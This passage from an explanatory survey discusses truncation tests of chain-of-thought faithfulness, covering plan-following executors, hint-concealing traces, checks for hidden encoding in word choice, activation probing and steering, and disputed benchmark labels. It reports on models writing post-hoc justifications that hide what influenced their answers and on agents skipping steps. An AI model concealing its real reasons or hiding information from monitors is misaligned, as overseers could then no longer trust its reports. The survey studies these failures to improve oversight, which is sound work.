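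If removing the later steps doesn't change the answer, the opening steps may already have determined it. Swaroop and colleagues interpret a small fall in the answer's probability this way. But the question alone may also be enough, so the curve has to include the empty prefix. If the share of matching answers rises from 45% with no text to 92% after the first step, that step matters a lot, and the curve is flat only from there on. In a long trace, this happens when the commitment boundary comes early. In a plan, an opening instruction to use last year's tax rates could determine the result of every later step. Changing that instruction while keeping the later steps would test this.

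When an executor works before it answers, the experimenter can look for the deleted steps in its actions, as with the coding agents that wrote tests their plans no longer mentioned. A forced answer leaves no actions to check. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may hold the information from reasoning steps in their parameters and use it without writing it down. They propose locating the parameters behind each step, altering them, and checking whether this harms the model's answer more than altering random parameters does.

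They did not run this experiment, but it could be done with the question about The Shins and Paramore. The experimenter would cut the trace before Paramore's date and edit the model so that it recalled 1990 instead of 2004. If the answer switched from yes to no, the model had been supplying the missing date from memory. An easier check is to ask about two invented bands and give their dates only in the text that the experimenter will cut.

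An executor that nearly always chooses option (A) will have a flat curve whether or not it uses its plan. Reordering the options reveals this bias, but correcting a score for it is harder, as the normalised scores for models of different sizes showed. In tasks without options, the executor may instead favour a default action, such as editing a file straight away.

On a very easy task, even a misleading plan may not change the answer, so the executor will seem to ignore its plan. Harder questions of the same kind can show whether it does. The errors that Jia and Mu planted in traces seldom led to wrong answers on school mathematics but usually did on harder calculations. A model that ignored its trace would have kept its answers on both.

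More than one of these explanations can apply to the same curve. An executor might ignore the plan on some questions and follow it needlessly on others, so experimenters should keep the results for each question as well as the averages.

### Two executors with the same curve

Suppose two executors each receive 100 four-step plans. One, the follower, carries out every step it is given. It always answers correctly when the plan is complete. It can also answer 90 of the questions with no plan, but it needs the last step for the other 10.

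The other, the improviser, never uses the plan. It always answers 80 questions correctly. On each of the remaining 20, it is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer, so any two runs agree on about 10 of them.

Both executors match their full-plan answers on 90 of the 100 questions, whether they are given no plan or only its first one, two or three steps. If the experimenter counts the original full-plan run as 100% agreement, the curves are identical, with an AOC of 0.09.

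Rerunning the full plan would distinguish the follower, which would match on all 100 questions, from the improviser, which would match on about 90. The improviser's mismatches are therefore noise. The experimenter can also separate them by rerunning only the questions that each executor gets wrong with no plan, about 10 for each. Scalena and colleagues similarly dropped questions that their models could answer immediately.

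| | Follower | Improviser |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with no plan, all questions | 90 of 100 | about 90 of 100 |
| Questions answered wrongly with no plan | 10 | about 10 |
| Of these, correct in a new run with no plan | 0 | about 5 |
| Of these, correct in a new run with the full plan | 10 | about 5 |

The plan now adds ten correct answers for the follower and none for the improviser. The new run with no plan is essential because the improviser got all of these questions wrong in the run that the experimenter used to select them. Compared with that run, the plan would seem to correct five of the improviser's answers.

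This selection makes dependence easier to detect, but it leaves few questions, so the results are imprecise. If an executor gets eight of ten right with the plan, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The remaining questions are also the hardest ones for the executor, so it may be unable to carry out the plan even if it attempts every step. Because each executor fails on different questions, a difference between two executors could come from the questions as well as from how much each depends on the plan.

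The selection also discards the 90 questions that the follower could answer alone. An overseer may care most about cases like these, such as a competent agent skipping a safety check on a routine job. The experimenter can study them by altering the plans. If each altered plan leads to a different but acceptable result, the follower's result should change on all 90 questions, while the improviser's should change no more often than in an ordinary rerun.

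### Text can be unnecessary and accurate, or necessary and misleading

Researchers often report truncation scores as measures of faithfulness. *CASE*, for example, includes early answering among its four faithfulness metrics and treats a higher score as more faithful. Lanham and colleagues were more cautious, writing that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful, though in fewer ways.

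In their question about the Huhulians, the trace could be unnecessary but accurate. A capable model might multiply 24% by 30% before it writes anything, get 7.2%, and then write out the same multiplication. Deleting the trace would not change the answer, even though the trace would correctly describe how the model reached it.

Text can also be necessary for an answer but omit something that influenced it. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model an algebra question, which it answered incorrectly with (E). When they added a hint pointing to the correct option, (B), the model wrote a coherent derivation of (B) and never mentioned the hint. They also tested traces like this one by deleting one step at a time. Traces that concealed a hint tended to receive higher dependence scores than genuine ones, so the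 scores would have misled a reader who used them to decide which traces to trust.

Lanham and colleagues tested two other ways a model's answer could depend on its trace even though the trace misleads the reader. The extra text might only give the model room for computation it never writes down. When they replaced traces with strings of dots, however, accuracy did not rise above its level with no trace. The model might also hide information in its choice of words, but when another model reworded the traces, accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task. These results are evidence against both possibilities for one model from 2023. A truncation test could not have ruled out either, because in both cases deleting the text would have changed the answer.

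They designed each test to rule out one kind of failure, and acknowledged that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. They could not say whether their list of possible failures was complete or how much weight each test deserved.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they change a model's input and compare its outputs. A model could pass even if one internal process produced its answer and another produced its explanation. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also point out that when reasoning barely improves performance, an unchanged answer can't show whether the model relied on its trace or on the question.

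They ran several of the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks to see whether the tests agreed, and the results differed widely. Their alternative compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They describe this test, too, as a measure of consistency.

The objection is a good reason not to call a truncation score a faithfulness score, but it does not undermine the claim about dependence, which concerns only how changing the text affects the answer. If deleting a step changes the answer well beyond the executor's normal variation, the step affected the answer, whatever happened inside the model.

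Measuring faithfulness requires comparing what the model depends on with what the text presents as its reasons. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, attempt this for reasoning traces. They first work out which earlier steps are needed to justify each later step logically. They then measure how much information the model takes from the earlier steps when it writes the later ones. If *D*₂ is the information from the steps that provide logical support and *D*₁ is any further information from the rest of the trace, then

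unfaithful share = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂).

If a model took three units of information from supporting steps and one unit from elsewhere, the unfaithful share would be 25%. The measure treats wasted effort separately, because a model can faithfully follow a detour that contributes nothing to the answer. A truncation curve does not separate these effects, since a cut removes supporting steps, unrelated steps and detours together. The measure covers only dependence within the trace, so it would not detect reliance on a hint in the question that the trace never mentions.

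### Steep curves can mislead too

A steep curve suggests that the answer depends on the text, but it can have other causes. If matches rise only when the last line is included, the model may be copying an answer stated there. The experimenter can check this by changing the stated answer and keeping the working, as Garcia did. If the model repeats the new answer, it is copying. The experimenter can also delete the last line and have the model rewrite it several times. If it keeps writing the same answer, the working led to that answer, even though the model could not give it when forced to answer immediately.

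Unfinished text can also push a model toward a wrong answer. After the first two sentences of the Huhulian trace, the last number is 24%, which is also option (B). A model forced to answer there might choose (B) even if it could have worked out 7.2% with no trace. Lanham and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they planted mistakes. In one case the altered reasoning reached 6%, which was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer.

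If the match rate falls below the no-text baseline, the remaining text may be misleading or confusing the model, because losing the later steps should not by itself make the model do worse than it would with no text. Cutting the text at the end of a calculation instead of in the middle, or adding a note that it is incomplete, should reduce the problem.

Formatting failures can make the curve steep even if the model's answers would not have changed. Suppose that after a cut, 60 of 100 answers match, 15 differ and 25 are unreadable. Counting the unreadable answers as mismatches gives a match rate of 60%. Leaving them out gives 80%, and if all of them would have matched, the rate would be 85%. Experimenters should report unreadable answers separately, particularly for agents, because a badly formatted command can end a run.

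### Finding the answer before the reasoning begins

If a curve is flat because the model already has an answer, researchers may be able to find that answer in the model's activations before it writes any reasoning. Cox and colleagues looked for it in the same five models (the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and three Qwen 2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters). They recorded each model's activations at the last token before its reasoning, averaged them separately for questions it later answered yes and questions it later answered no, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then tested whether the position of a new question's activations along this direction predicted the model's final answer.

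They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question ranks above a randomly chosen "no" question. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For every model, AUC was above 0.98 on anachronisms and social behaviour. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sports statements and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

On anachronisms and social behaviour, this agrees with the removal test, in which the models kept nearly all their answers. The two methods agree less well on logic puzzles. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model kept all 50 of its answers when the trace was removed, but its AUC was only 0.71. It may have worked out the answer only when the prompt demanded one. The method behind that AUC may also have missed an answer that was present in another form. Either way, a flat result does not prove that the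 model had settled on an answer before it began to reason.

A predictable answer may also have no effect on the final one, so the researchers tried to change it by pushing the model's activations along the "yes" or "no" direction as it wrote. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions. The "yes" and "no" pushes flipped more answers than the random ones, particularly in the larger models. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a statement about the footballer Lionel Messi, but after the push it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and changed its answer. In another, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then concluded that this was implausible.

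Cox and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the direction carries a meaningful answer and that the push does not simply damage the model's reasoning. But many of the altered traces were incoherent. In a sample of 200 classified by a language model, 108 contained both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from steering the last few words directly. They acknowledge this and leave open whether they changed an answer the model already had.

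The results were weaker for gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason at length. AUC was considerably lower than for the other models on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, where the model's answers could be predicted in advance, steering flipped hardly any more of them than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on what they write, though they note that their steering method may not suit these models. One small reasoning model is too little evidence to establish whether current systems rely more on what they write.

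### Comparing scores with human labels

Truncation scores can also be checked against people's judgments of individual traces. Early answering agreed poorly with the expert labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*, and not only on the algebra task. Its agreement score, where 0 is chance, averaged about 6 out of 100 across all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks, and was below chance in seven of them. Planting mistakes did better, averaging about 20.

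Angdembay and colleagues examined the benchmark's data for the two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. They focused on a score for how much the answer's probability changes when one step is missing. Traces that people labelled faithful tended to score lower (AUC 0.35), the opposite of what we would expect if high dependence indicated faithfulness. A related score, based on how much the answer probabilities change from each prefix to the next, also tended to be lower for faithful traces (AUC 0.37).

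The reversal was strongest among correct answers, where the average step-removal score was 0.23 for traces labelled faithful and 0.41 for those labelled post-hoc. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, but one that has constructed a justification for its answer may not be able to. If so, a flat curve on correct answers could be a sign of good reasoning.

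How the experts chose their labels may explain part of the reversal. They couldn't see inside the models either, so they judged from the text, where the most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step. A trace that skips steps has less repetition, which could make the answer depend more on each remaining step. The labels also overlap heavily with accuracy. In the data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer, and knowing whether the answer was wrong predicted the label better (0.70) than either score did, even after reversing the scores. A language model that read the traces did better (0.78), but it used the same kind of evidence as the experts.

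Some labels are also questionable. One question asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep", concluded that it had never stood for "Cessation Of Motor Activity", and chose the correct option. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it does not appear to overturn anything. The two experts agreed closely only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they could not resolve. Until a correction in July 2026, the data's documentation also swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers.

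These labels are too uncertain to show that truncation fails as a test, but they also don't support using it to judge individual traces. A model whose reason for an answer is already known would be a firmer standard. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models so that researchers know which of two explanations is faithful, then counts how often a metric scores that explanation higher. According to Angdembay and colleagues, prominent faithfulness metrics have often done no better than random baselines under causal evaluation.
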